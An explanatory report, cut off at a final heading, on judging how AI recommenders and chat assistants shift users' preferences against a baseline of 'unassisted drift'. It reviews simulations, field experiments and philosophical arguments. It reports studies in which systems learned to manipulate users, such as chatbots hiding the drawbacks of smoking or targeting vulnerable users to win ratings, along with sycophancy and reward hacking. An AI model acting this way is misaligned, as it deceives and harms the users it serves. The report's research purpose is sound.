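# Does preference change that would have happened without an AI system deserve priority?

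## Why judging an AI system's influence needs a reference point

People's preferences change over their lives. Tastes shift with age, company and habit, and some of the change is caused by people who are paid to cause it, such as advertisers and political campaigners. AI systems now influence preferences too. Recommender systems pick which videos, posts or products a person sees next, and many people take personal questions to chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. AI safety researchers have proposed ways to detect when such a system is manipulating its users. Several of these proposals rely on a comparison with the preference change that would have happened without the system, and some treat that change as the acceptable kind. It is hard to say whether they are right, because advertising, media and social pressure already shape much of what would have happened anyway.

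In this report, a preference is a person's ranking of options, or how strongly they want something, at a given time. Others define it differently. Economists often infer preferences from choices, while other researchers ask people directly, and the two methods can give different answers. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, use a broader definition that includes any mental process, conscious or not, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking. The most important part of our definition is "at a given time", because preferences change. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect evidence from psychology and economics that preferences change with life stage, with hunger and arousal, and even with the act of choosing, since people often come to value an option more after picking it.

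### How a system gains by changing what people want

Engineers train a recommender to raise a score, and the score is usually some form of engagement, such as clicks. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out that a system whose job is to predict clicks has two ways to improve. It can make better predictions, or it can change its users so that they become easier to predict. Nobody has to intend the latter. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, and the score contains no record of how it rose. In a toy simulation of news recommendation, the three researchers added an outer training loop that repeatedly copied the best performers among several recommenders. User interests then drifted earlier, faster and further, although nobody had changed the score. (They had built some drift into the simulation from the start, so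 the finding concerns the increase.)

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why a platform may benefit more from some user tastes than others. The platform may have more content for some tastes, and strong tastes may produce more engagement than lukewarm ones. The researchers simulated users who chose less randomly, and so engaged more, when they had certain tastes. A recommender that planned for long-run engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for one that pursued immediate engagement. Judged by the users' initial preferences, the same recommendations scored −0.08 and 1.99, so the long-run recommender gained engagement with material that users would not originally have valued. The researchers chose a setting where the incentive to shift preferences would have an effect, so the results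 demonstrate a mechanism but do not show how common it is on real platforms.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob dislikes them, so the first showing scores −100, but it also turns him into a believer who rates each further showing at +100. The running total is −100 after one showing, 0 after two and +100 after three. Any system that plans at least three steps ahead and scores each showing by Bob's preferences at the time does best by converting him.

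A chat assistant is more likely to be scored on approval or satisfaction. In another example from the same paper, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. If the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, the assistant may score higher by soothing her worries about her health than by holding her to the plan. Alice ends up eating badly and is content with it.

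In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. Some users were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation higher. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. In another setting, involving therapy, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify them and to behave properly with nearly everyone else. Williams and his co-authors concede that the smoking set-up is unrealistic.

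Real products supply weaker but relevant evidence. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the GPT-4o model that validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes contributed to the problem. Users in the trial before launch had seemed to like the new version, but OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Claude had rated. Conversations with a marked potential to distort someone's beliefs, value judgments or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in 0.076% of a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations. The researchers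 also selected among replies using a standard preference model, which scores replies in place of human raters during training. This barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. Neither source tracks anyone's wants over time, but they do show that people sometimes approve of replies that may serve them badly, and that a system trained on approval can be rewarded for such replies.

All of this can happen without anyone intending it, but a system's owner may also intend it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term *preference laundering* for a system that gradually shifts a user's wants in commercially or politically valuable directions while appearing only to serve them. A personalised assistant can tailor its appeal to one person, whereas traditional advertising has to appeal broadly.

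### Compared with what?

Suppose a woman uses a video app for six months and becomes much keener on cycling. Over the same months, her sister buys a bicycle, the weather improves and a manufacturer runs a large advertising campaign, all of which could also explain the change. Saying that the app influenced her means that she would otherwise have been different, and the claim is incomplete until somebody specifies the "otherwise". In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues asked "relative to what?" and answered that the reference point is how a person's preferences would have evolved without the system.

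That answer is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened under conditions that did not hold. *Unassisted drift*, known in the technical papers as natural preference shift, is the change in a person's preferences that would have happened without the AI system under judgment. "Unassisted" means only that this one system is absent. Everything else stays in place, including the sister, the bicycle advertisements and every other AI product the woman uses. Estimating the drift requires a stand-in for the missing system, such as a hypothetical version that does nothing or one that shows items at random.

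A *baseline* is the reference point for measuring influence, and an *induced shift* is the difference between the preferences a person has after using the system and those they would have had under the baseline. A system therefore has an induced shift only relative to a baseline, and choosing a different baseline can change the shift even if nothing about the person or the system changes.

The two main baselines researchers have proposed are a person's starting preferences and the preferences they would have drifted to without the system. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues used both, but called starting preferences a "very crude" choice, since people routinely change their minds and nobody wants a recommender that works to keep them as they were. Two years earlier, Krueger and colleagues had similarly separated changes a system causes from changes it doesn't, such as the winter snow that a crash-prediction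 program meets after learning on summer roads. In a footnote they add that designers should not try to prevent preference changes that occur "naturally", for example through good arguments or evidence. These examples are favourable ones, since a betting advert can also reach people without any help from the algorithm, and it is neither a good argument nor evidence.

Other baselines are possible. Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how far and how fast a system may move someone away from a reference path, and they let the path depend on the setting. Minimal intervention may be a suitable reference for some uses. For an educational program, they suggest comparing the pupil with one who had a human tutor.

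### The gambler and the two assistants

An invented case shows how much the choice of reference point matters. A man's wish to gamble stands at 4 out of 10. He is about to see a series of betting adverts that would raise it to 7 if no assistant intervened. Assistant A filters out the adverts, and his wish stays at 4. Assistant B promotes bets itself, and his wish rises to 7.

| | Assistant A (filters adverts) | Assistant B (promotes bets) |
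|---|---|---|
| Wish to gamble at the start | 4 | 4 |
| Wish after using the assistant | 4 | 7 |
| Wish without the assistant | 7 | 7 |
| Induced shift from starting preferences | 0 | +3 |
| Induced shift from unassisted drift | −3 | 0 |

A reviewer who measures influence from people's starting preferences clears A and flags B. A reviewer who measures it from where those preferences would have drifted without the AI system reaches the opposite verdicts, even though both agree on every fact in the first three rows.

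Most people will feel that the reviewer who flagged B got it right, but that does not make starting preferences the safer baseline in general. Suppose instead that the man is losing interest in gambling and would drop from 4 to 1 without any assistant, but an assistant keeps showing him betting tips and he stays at 4. The shift is 0 measured from his starting preferences and +3 measured from unassisted drift, so only the reviewer who uses drift notices that something has kept him gambling.

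Starting preferences are no more neutral than the drift that follows, because whenever measurement begins, they are already partly the result of earlier drift. The man's 4, for example, may partly reflect years of betting adverts around football matches. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that people may adapt their preferences to constrained circumstances, in which case what they want now is a poor guide to what they would want if they were well informed. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences.

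Both baselines also leave out how each system influenced the man. B did increase his wish to gamble. Its shift from unassisted drift is 0 only because the adverts would have had the same effect without B, and comparing end points doesn't show which of them caused the change. Neither number depends on whether the man asked A to block the adverts or A blocked them without telling him, which many people would consider the most important fact about A.

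### A zero point and a standard

In their disagreement, the two reviewers conflate two questions: whether the preference change that would have happened without an AI system is a useful baseline for measuring the system's influence, and whether it is a standard for what is acceptable.

A's −3 is measured from a reference point, as altitude is measured from sea level. It means that the man wants to gamble three points less than he would have without A, which is true whatever one thinks of gambling. A complaint against A needs the further premise that 7 was an acceptable place for him to end up and that A owed someone a justification for keeping him from it. The general form of this premise is *normative priority*, the claim that a change is acceptable, or presumed acceptable, because it would have happened without the AI. Someone could approve of a particular piece of drift for a different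 reason, such as that the person learned from experience, without giving drift as such any priority. Critics can also ask whether the claim amounts to status-quo bias, which means favouring the existing or default option without a further reason.

"Acceptable" is a stronger claim than "presumed acceptable". On the stronger reading, the −3 counts against A, and nothing counts against B. On the weaker reading, the −3 is only a reason to investigate, and the investigation may favour A if betting adverts turn out to have caused the drift.

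Unassisted drift, the preference change that would have happened without the AI system, is a good zero point for measuring the system's influence if someone can estimate it and the estimate isolates what the system contributed. It is a good standard for judging where a person ends up only if being close to it is a reason to accept that outcome. These claims need different evidence. More accurate estimates of drift would not support the moral claim, and the measurement would still work even if advertising, which contributes to drift, were shown to be very harmful.

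The technical work does not always keep the zero point separate from the standard. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues offered natural drift as one candidate for *safe shifts*, preference changes that designers trust enough to use as a standard, flagging whatever departs far from them. They treat a flag as a reason to investigate and expect some flagged systems to turn out harmless. But they also trained a recommender on an objective that includes closeness to the safe shifts. That objective penalizes a departure whether or not anybody has investigated it, so it uses the zero point as a standard. Kanwal and Tran are more explicit about the distinction. They write that a no-intervention baseline is appropriate for limiting manipulation but insufficient where the path a person is already on contains a harm, such as addiction. The gambler could well be such a person. A large induced shift is also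 not enough to show harm, since much of the influence AI systems have on people is benign or even beneficial, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Someone who has separated the questions can take one of three positions. On the priority view, unassisted drift, meaning change that would have happened without the AI, is acceptable or presumed so, and departures from it need defending. On the no-special-standing view, unassisted drift earns no moral credit from the absence of one AI system, because advertisers, media companies and other people with their own purposes have already shaped it. The measurement-only view uses unassisted drift as the zero point for measuring how much a system changed someone, but judges the change by another standard, such as the means the system used or what the person would endorse.

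## How change without the AI is defined and computed

Nobody can directly observe unassisted drift, the preference change that would have happened without an AI system, but two 2022 papers propose ways to compute it. Carroll and colleagues simulate how people's preferences would change under a substitute for the system, then train the system to keep preferences close to that path. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calculates a system's reward as if it had left people's preferences alone, so changing them earns it no extra reward. In their experiments, both groups used a recommender that shows items at random to represent having no recommender.

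### From clicks to preferences

A platform's logs record what it showed each person and what they picked, but not what they wanted. To model what people wanted, Carroll and colleagues describe people and items with lists of numbers. Suppose videos differ only in how much cycling and how much cooking they contain. A pure cycling video is (1, 0), a pure cooking video is (0, 1), and a woman who likes both but prefers cycling is (0.8, 0.6). A video's value to her is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, which is 0.8 for the cycling video and 0.6 for the cooking one. The researchers call this value "engagement".

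They also need a *choice model*, a rule that links what people want to what they pick. In their model, people are more likely to pick an item the more they value it and the more of the list it takes up, but they don't always pick their favourite.

Next, the researchers train a neural network on the logs. The network estimates what a person will want next from everything they have seen and picked so far. The choice model uses this estimate to predict their next pick, and training adjusts the network until the predictions match the picks people actually made. The network infers how preferences change from the way picks change over a series of lists, so nobody has to specify this by hand.

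The method's weak point is its assumption that the researchers know the choice model. They argue that the problem looks too hard without some such assumption, because the logs contain only choices, and a change in choices could reflect either new preferences or a new way of choosing. Even with the assumption, different estimates of someone's preferences can predict the same choices. When the researchers gave the network a somewhat inaccurate choice model, its preference estimates stayed fairly accurate, but both these estimates and its predictions of people's choices got worse as the inaccuracy grew. The drop in prediction accuracy is useful because a platform can never check predicted preferences, but it can compare predicted choices with real ones.

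Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, object to the common practice of using one choice model for everybody in recommender simulations, because it overlooks differences in how people decide. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) criticise models of changing preferences more generally, because they give little account of their psychological basis and make implausible predictions.

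A recent field experiment shows how easy it is to misread the logs. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo (2026) studied a short-video platform's campaign of sleep reminders, which was meant to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. Luo argues that the campaign revealed strong demand for the promoted content, which the recommender had not detected through routine use, and that the recommender then kept serving it. If so, people's choices changed because the platform detected an existing preference, but the logs would look much the same if the campaign had created a new one. Carroll's network accounts for what was on offer, so it could in principle distinguish these cases, but only if the choice model is right and the logs record what people did when such content was offered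 earlier.

### Replaying a person's history under another recommender

Once the network works, the researchers can test a recommender that no real person has used. The program takes someone's history, has the new recommender produce a list, simulates a pick from it, adds the list and the pick to the history, and repeats. After many runs, it averages the results to estimate what the person would want at each later step. The estimates are more trustworthy if the logs come from many different recommenders, because the new one will produce histories that the network wasn't trained on.

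A simulation that starts from today can't fully show what would have happened without the system, because its starting point includes the current recommender's past effects on people. A woman who has used a video app for five years, for example, may have acquired many of her tastes there. To address this, Carroll and colleagues train another network to estimate what a person wanted at the beginning from what they picked later. They can then simulate how that person's preferences would have changed under a different recommender. These estimates were somewhat less accurate than predictions about the future, partly because any error in the reconstructed starting point carries over.

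"Without the system" can mean without it from now on or without it from the start. For a long-standing user, the two definitions may give very different results, and a reviewer who chooses "from now on" will miss any influence that was complete before the review began.

### The distance formula

Carroll and colleagues compare the path that a recommender produces with a safe shift, a change that designers trust. At each step they take the item the person picked and value it twice, first by the preferences the person has under the recommender and then by the preferences they would have had under the safe shift. They subtract the second value from the first, average over the different ways the run could have gone, and add up the differences across all the steps:

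D = Σₜ E[ xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · vₜ ]

Here xₜ is the item picked at step t, uₜ is the person's preferences under the recommender, and vₜ is their preferences under the safe shift. The dot means the multiplying and adding described above, E means the average, and Σ means the sum.

Suppose the woman at (0.8, 0.6) would have been at (0.6, 0.8) under the safe shift, liking cooking more than cycling. She picks the cycling video. It is worth 0.8 to her now and would have been worth 0.6 to her under the safe shift, so this step adds 0.2 to the distance. A large total distance means the recommender is succeeding with material that people would have valued less under the safe shift.

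The formula measures how much the shift mattered for the items she picked, rather than how far her preferences are from the safe shift. If she picks the cooking video, the step contributes −0.2, although her preferences are exactly as far from the safe shift as before. If she picks a video that is half cycling and half cooking, the two values are equal and the step contributes nothing. A recommender could therefore change someone considerably with little effect on the result, if it then showed them things that both versions of the person would like equally. The researchers present the formula as one option that others could easily replace.

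Their two safe shifts are no shift at all, so that v stays at the person's starting preferences, and unassisted drift. They measure the distance from each and subtract both from the engagement score when they train the recommender. Because the distance formula already contains the engagement score, the algebra simplifies. With the weights they chose, the recommender tries to maximise

xₜ · uₜ + xₜ · u₀ + xₜ · rₜ

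where u₀ is the person's starting preferences and rₜ is their estimated unassisted preferences. In other words, it earns points for an item three times over, according to how much the person values it now, how much they would have valued it at the beginning, and how much they would have valued it if unassisted drift had run its course.

The person still chooses from the list with their actual preferences. The recommender can therefore earn points by keeping people's preferences where the baseline puts them, so that they keep picking items that score well by the baseline. A designer may not want this. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this danger for starting preferences, and the same reasoning applies to unassisted drift. If betting adverts would have made a man keener on gambling, a recommender trained in this way has some incentive to let him become keener.

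### An all-knowing user, an absent AI and a random feed

The researchers define "natural" preference change using an ideal user who has access to all the content, not just a small or biased list, can take all of it in, and has full control over how their own preferences develop. Since no such users exist to supply data, the researchers substitute a *random recommender*, which fills each list by drawing at random from the available content. They argue that a random recommender at least removes the system's ability to steer users, and they describe it as an approximation to having no recommender at all.

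Life with full information and control over how one's tastes develop is different from life without the system, and a random feed reproduces neither. People who receive a random feed see only a short list, so they still know little about what else is on offer, and they have no control over how their tastes develop. Someone with no recommender might search for things, ask friends, watch television or go out, and hardly any of this resembles being shown random videos.

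The gambling example shows how much the standards can differ. The man's wish to gamble starts at 4 out of 10. If he understood the odds, knew of every other way to spend a Saturday and could decide which of his wishes to encourage, it might fall to 2. Without any assistant, the betting adverts raise it to 7. A random feed that takes up some of his evening and contains a little betting promotion might leave him at 5. If an assistant also leaves him at 5, its influence is 0 measured from the random feed, −2 from the case without an assistant and +3 from the all-knowing version of himself.

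The difference between the ideal and what the method computes matters most when someone treats the baseline as a moral standard. A person might understandably defer to the preferences they would develop with full knowledge and full control, since ignorance and manipulation are common reasons to distrust a preference and the ideal excludes both. Someone who was merely shown random videos has neither full knowledge nor full control. If people find natural preference shift attractive because of the ideal, that doesn't yet give them a reason to trust the number the method produces.

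Random selection also cannot correct the mix of videos on a platform. If a third of them promote gambling, about a third of a random feed will too. Creators make what they expect to earn from, which often depends on what the platform's recommender has rewarded in the past, and advertisers add their own material. A random feed therefore removes the recommender's choices about one person but keeps any effect it has had on which videos are available.

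### What the simulation found

Carroll and colleagues tested all this only on simulated users, because they needed to compare their estimates with true preferences, which are not recorded for real people. They represented each preference as a direction on a circle, given by a single angle. Every user's preference started near 130 degrees. The logs contained 10,000 histories of 10 steps each, and they trained the network on 7,500 of them.

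The simulated users tended to adopt preferences they expected to give them more engagement, while keeping some of what they already wanted. They were easy to please when their preferences were around 80 degrees, and easiest to please around 270. With a random feed, their preferences stayed fairly spread out and drifted towards 80. A recommender that planned for long-run engagement moved them towards 270 and concentrated them there. So even the "natural" drift under the random feed was towards preferences that were easier to satisfy, which resembles the adaptive preferences that philosophers worry about. The researchers had built this tendency into the users, and it was present whichever recommender served them.

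The table gives average total scores. Each column values the same picks by a different set of preferences.

| Recommender | By preferences at the time (engagement) | By starting preferences | By unassisted preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-run, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Long-run, no penalty, trained on the learned network | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 |
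| Long-run, with penalty, trained on the learned network | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 |

The long-run recommender scored −1.09 without the penalty and 4.57 with it when judged by the preferences users would have had with a random feed. With the penalty, it had about 30% less engagement but showed people things they would have liked under those preferences.

These figures come from training the recommender directly on the simulated users, which on a real platform would be like experimenting on the public. A platform would want to train it on the learned network first, and the last two rows of the table show that this worked almost as well. It is less clear whether the platform could measure the problem, because it would have only the network's estimates and not the true figures. When the researchers used the network to judge the recommenders by unassisted preferences, the unpenalized long-run recommender's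 estimated score was 2.05 and its true score was −1.09. The penalized recommender's estimated score was 3.88 and its true score was 4.57. The estimates ranked the two correctly but showed only about a third of the real gap, and they gave a respectable score to a system that was mostly showing people things they would otherwise have disliked.

Two features of the test made the baseline easier to estimate than it would normally be. The researchers spread the content evenly around the circle, so a random feed leaned in no direction, which a real platform can't count on. They also generated the logs from recommenders that resembled the random one. Roughly two lists in five were identical to what the random recommender would have shown, so the network had already seen much of the baseline before it had to predict it. A company whose feeds are almost entirely personalized would have far less data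 about the baseline.

The results also can't isolate the effect of unassisted drift, because the penalty gave starting preferences equal weight. The penalized recommender scored higher when judged by starting preferences (6.21) than by unassisted preferences (4.57) or the preferences people had at the time (5.28).

### Taking away the reward for changing people

Farquhar and colleagues think designers should not have to decide which preferences are good. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what it should be like and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Users' preferences are one of their main examples. They try to ensure that a system gains nothing by affecting preferences, rather than to stop it from affecting them at all.

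In simplified form, an ordinary system chooses the action a that maximises R(a, Zₐ), where R is the reward and Zₐ is the preferences people will have as a result of the action. The modified system maximises R(a, Z₀), where Z₀ is the preferences people would have had if the system had taken some default action. Changing what people want can no longer raise the reward, because the calculation never uses the changed preferences. The researchers call this a path-specific objective because it counts only some of the paths by which an action affects the reward, leaving out those that pass through people's preferences.

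They illustrate the idea with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. The modified agent calculates its reward as if the person were still standing there whatever it did, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. But if the person falls in by accident, the modified agent takes the short route and earns the 10 points.

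A recommender of this kind would have no incentive to make a man want to gamble. If adverts had already made him want to, it would serve that desire as readily as any other. Carroll's penalty weakens but does not remove the incentive to change people, because it keeps the reward for satisfying whatever preferences they end up with and adds two other rewards.

To use the method, designers must estimate Z₀, which Farquhar and colleagues call the "natural" distribution. They suggest three ways of doing it:

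- Simulate how preferences would develop under a default policy that the designers consider trustworthy. The researchers regard this as the most principled way, if the simulation is good enough.
- Assume a rule for how preferences usually develop, such as that people's favourite topics slowly become stronger favourites.
- Freeze preferences at their current state, which is reasonable if designers can record them and expect little change.

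The default policy could be an inaction policy, meaning a hypothetical version of the system that does nothing, or a random recommender. Even a poor estimate of people's preferences under that policy removes the system's incentive to change them, provided that the estimate does not depend on what the system does. A poor estimate will still make recommendations worse, because the system learns to satisfy the estimated preferences rather than those of its actual users. But the method doesn't require believing that the "natural" preferences are better than the ones people actually develop, so it depends much less on normative priority than a penalty for departing from them does.

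The estimate is still hard to get, because no experiment can measure the quantity the method requires for effects more than one step ahead. Such an experiment would need a person to respond to a video as someone who had seen it, while their preferences developed as if they had not. A simulation can produce this combination, but only if its designers already know what influences what.

### Drift under a random policy

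Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated news recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built two years earlier, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users became more interested in the topics they saw, and those who clicked on an article became more likely to return. The researchers treated interests as delicate but loyalty as something the recommender could try to influence, because they thought a service may try to win loyal users by being good. All three ways of estimating the natural distribution slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts, though the default policy slowed it slightly more than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, and users' loyalty changed about as fast as before.

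The drift continued even though the recommender no longer gained from it. An accurate recommender shows people more of what they like, and in this simulation seeing more of a topic made people like it more, so their interests kept narrowing. The method is safe only where preferences are what the researchers call *stable*, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to damage them. They suggest that political preferences may be stable, because these already withstand competing pressures. The assumption could fail, they say, if the content that someone finds most interesting also radicalizes them, because a recommender could then radicalize them just by recommending accurately.

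Even a completely random policy caused some drift in people's interests. Seeing articles was the only thing that changed interests in this simulation, so there would have been no drift without a recommender. A reviewer who used the random policy to represent the absence of a recommender would therefore wrongly count the effects of showing people articles as change that would have happened anyway.

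### Later work and real users

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested either method on real users. Most of the later work is theoretical. In 2024, Carroll and a different group of co-authors compared eight training objectives for people whose preferences change, and in 2026 Kanwal and Tran replaced the penalty with their cap on how far and how fast a system may move someone. A recommender can offset the penalty for a large shift with enough engagement, but it can't exceed the cap however much engagement it gains. However, the cap compares only the average result under the system with the average result under the baseline. A system equally likely to raise someone's wish to gamble by 3 points or lower it by 3 would pass, because the expected change would be zero. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the limits or how to measure the distance, and they report no experiment.

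*MONA* (2025) describes a training method that uses no baseline. The method addresses reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to raise its score over several steps, and the paper uses the same mathematical test for incentives as Farquhar and colleagues. An agent trained this way has an incentive to control only the state that its action immediately produces, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state that its action can affect. The paper is not about preferences, but if someone applied the method to a recommender, the system would have no reason to spend a month cultivating a taste in a user. It could still raise its score through a change that happened in one step.

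A company whose models could predict unassisted preference change well enough to protect it would also know a good deal about how to redirect it. *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) reviews methods that steer users smoothly towards chosen items or topics while keeping them satisfied, and lists effective advertising among the benefits. It notes that most earlier work does not clearly specify how to choose the targets.

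Live systems provide some evidence on parts of the problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses a video recommender designed on the assumption that recommendations change users over time. One modification raised watch time by 0.85%, but the published tests did not establish whether any of the increase came from such changes. The incentive that worries Carroll and Farquhar may well operate in such systems, but tests of this kind would not reveal it.

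The experiment in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025), run with an Indian video platform, is the closest thing to a random recommender for real people. About 2 million users received random posts in place of their personalized feed, while 6 million kept the normal one. The random posts were drawn from an average user's feed, so they reflected what the platform usually showed people. The average user who received them saw 27% fewer posts that were hostile to minorities. But users who had previously seen the least of this material now saw more of it, about 13 posts a month compared with 10 for similar users with the normal feed.

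Carroll's simulated users had to pick something from every list, but real users given the random feed cut their time on the platform by 35%, and those whose use fell most reported spending more time on other apps. So the experiment compared a personalized feed with a random feed plus whatever else people watched instead. In a later survey of more than 8,000 users, political attitudes did not differ between the groups, and Kalra could rule out differences as small as 5 percentage points. This suggests that a month or so of personalized videos did little to these attitudes beyond what a random feed would have done. The experiment doesn't show how either feed affected attitudes compared with no feed, because everyone in it had one.

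Studies of chatbots face the same difficulty in choosing a comparison. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) asked 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India for their views on questions of public policy, finance or health. Some then talked to a Google model instructed to argue for one side, while others read information cards that the researchers had also selected to favour one outcome. This is a sensible way to test whether a chatbot is more persuasive than biased cards. But it counts the cards' own influence as zero, so a chatbot that was as persuasive as the cards would appear to have had no effect, however much both had influenced people.

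## The case for giving unassisted drift priority

A study that compares a chatbot with a set of slanted information cards counts the cards' own influence as zero. Someone who gives priority to unassisted drift makes a similar choice on a much larger scale and needs a reason for it. The technical papers give their reasons briefly, but moral philosophers have argued for decades about whether it matters how people came to want what they want, and a good defence of giving drift priority can borrow from their arguments.

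### A designer answers for the difference the system makes

People are generally answerable for what they do, not for everything that happens around them. If betting adverts make a man keener to gamble, the bookmaker is answerable for that, and the engineers of a music app he uses are not. The engineers would be answerable if their app made him keener to gamble. Unassisted drift marks this boundary because it is the change that would have happened whatever the engineers had built, while the rest of the change is a result of what they built.

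One can accept this argument without thinking that the drift is good. The man may be heading for ruin, and the engineers need only say that somebody else is responsible. But because the argument concerns only who is responsible for a change, it can't establish that the change is acceptable. Someone with no duty to prevent a change may still be free to prevent it, and may deserve thanks for doing so.

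Making a difference isn't enough for blame either. The 2020 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes causing an outcome from being morally responsible for it, since young children cause many things they shouldn't be blamed for. A designer whose app gets a woman into cycling has made a difference but done nothing wrong. An induced shift is therefore a reason to ask for an explanation, which is all the weaker version of normative priority requires.

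The argument faces a problem when a system is the first to cause a change that something else would have caused anyway. Philosophers call this pre-emption. Assistant B, which promotes bets, is an example. Either B or the betting adverts would be enough to raise the man's wish to gamble from 4 to 7, and the two together raise it no further.

| Wish to gamble | Without the adverts | With the adverts |
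|---|---|---|
| Without Assistant B | 4 | 7 |
| With Assistant B | 7 | 7 |

Suppose B's messages reach him first and persuade him before he sees the adverts. B's shift from unassisted drift is still 0, as the right-hand column shows, so by that measure B's designer is not responsible for the change, even though B did all the persuading.

Few people would accept this excuse elsewhere. *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* describes a case that Pereboom, a philosopher who doubts that anyone has free will, devised for a different purpose. Joe is thinking of cheating on his taxes. Without his knowledge, a neuroscientist has put a device in his brain that will make him cheat if he starts to pay serious attention to the moral reasons against it. He never does, so the device stays idle and he decides to cheat on his own. Pereboom judges that Joe is to blame, even though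 the device would have ensured the same choice. Critics dispute whether Joe could have chosen otherwise, but B's designer could certainly have built something else, so the designer can't use that objection as a defense.

The bookmaker can use the same excuse. Without the adverts, B would have taken the man to 7, so the adverts made no difference either. Each company can point to the other, so nobody is held responsible for the three-point change, even though something caused it. The same excuse could be made for two AI systems, because the unassisted drift for each includes the effects of the other.

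A defender of the argument can reply that designers are responsible for what their systems do, not for a difference between end points. To find B's contribution, a reviewer would imagine that there were no adverts and use the left-hand column, where B raises the man's wish from 4 to 7. This gives the right answer, but the column describes a world without adverts, which is not unassisted drift. Before choosing that column, the reviewer also has to know that B persuaded the man. If the adverts had persuaded him first, a reviewer using the same column would blame B for something the adverts did. The argument survives in a weaker form, in which a large shift calls for an explanation but a shift of zero doesn't clear anyone of responsibility.

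Who acted first may matter much less to the man himself. In *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, De Marco and Cyr (2024) imagine that Mac is on his way to rewrite a woman's values with a machine when Tom, who has an identical machine, accidentally does it before him. Mac finds her values already changed and does nothing further, and she kills someone. De Marco and Cyr find it implausible that her responsibility for the killing depends on which man set off his machine. Who acts first affects who must answer for a change, but the change may be just as bad for the person either way.

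### Nobody should write the list of good preferences

Anyone who steers people's preferences has to decide which ones are desirable, and Farquhar and colleagues call writing these down an "unenviable task". There may be no correct ethical ranking of people's tastes and political views. Even if there is one, it may be wrong to build it into a product, or the designers may be the wrong people to describe it. A person's role can also require them to set such rankings aside, as when a judge has to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

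The comparison with a judge is useful because it applies even when designers are right about what would be good for users. A company might know that many of its users would be happier if they gambled less, but those users didn't appoint it to improve them and can't vote it out. They also disagree about what a good life contains, so imposing any single answer would override many of them. If unassisted drift has priority, the company should not try to steer their preferences.

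But giving unassisted drift priority still favours the preferences it leads to. A designer who can't rank preferences can't rank a wish of 7 above a wish of 4, and a system that moves the man towards 7 because he was heading there anyway is still steering him. Farquhar and colleagues admit that even deciding which aspects of people to protect from a system's influence is "a complicated ethical decision".

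The best answer is to stop steering people's preferences, rather than to steer them towards where they would have drifted unassisted. Farquhar and colleagues' method removes the reward for changing people, so a system has no incentive to push the man up to 7 or to hold him at 4.

A system that isn't designed to change a user's preferences will still affect them, since almost anything it shows the user might. The argument from humility therefore also assumes that influence nobody is aiming for will mostly do no harm. Farquhar and colleagues' method relies on this kind of stability, which they illustrate with a puzzle box. Pressing the right spots opens the box easily, but fumbling with it, or even using it as a mallet, does not. They also give the example of a program that makes users type out a full command before it deletes their work. This makes accidents unlikely, but an intruder can type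 the command as easily as anyone else. They treat preference manipulation as a typical case, in which people are fairly safe from accidents but poorly protected against someone who is trying to manipulate them.

Whether preferences are stable is an open question. A single example of harm can show that a preference is unstable, but showing that it is stable would take evidence about all the ordinary things a system might do. Stability will also vary from person to person. For example, a man who used to have a gambling problem could start again because a recommender showed him a horse race, even if the recommender gains nothing from his gambling.

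A member of Carroll's 2022 team defends drift on a slightly different ground, in a comment on Nora Ammann's *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*. The commenter argues that if designers judge a system by the preferences people would have had without it, the system won't drive people into states that are bad by those preferences. This may block some beneficial changes, but it prevents the system's effect from being arbitrarily bad. How much protection users get depends on what those preferences are. If a man's wish to gamble would have reached 7 without the system, an evening of betting tips still counts as good by that standard.

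### Many influences against one optimiser

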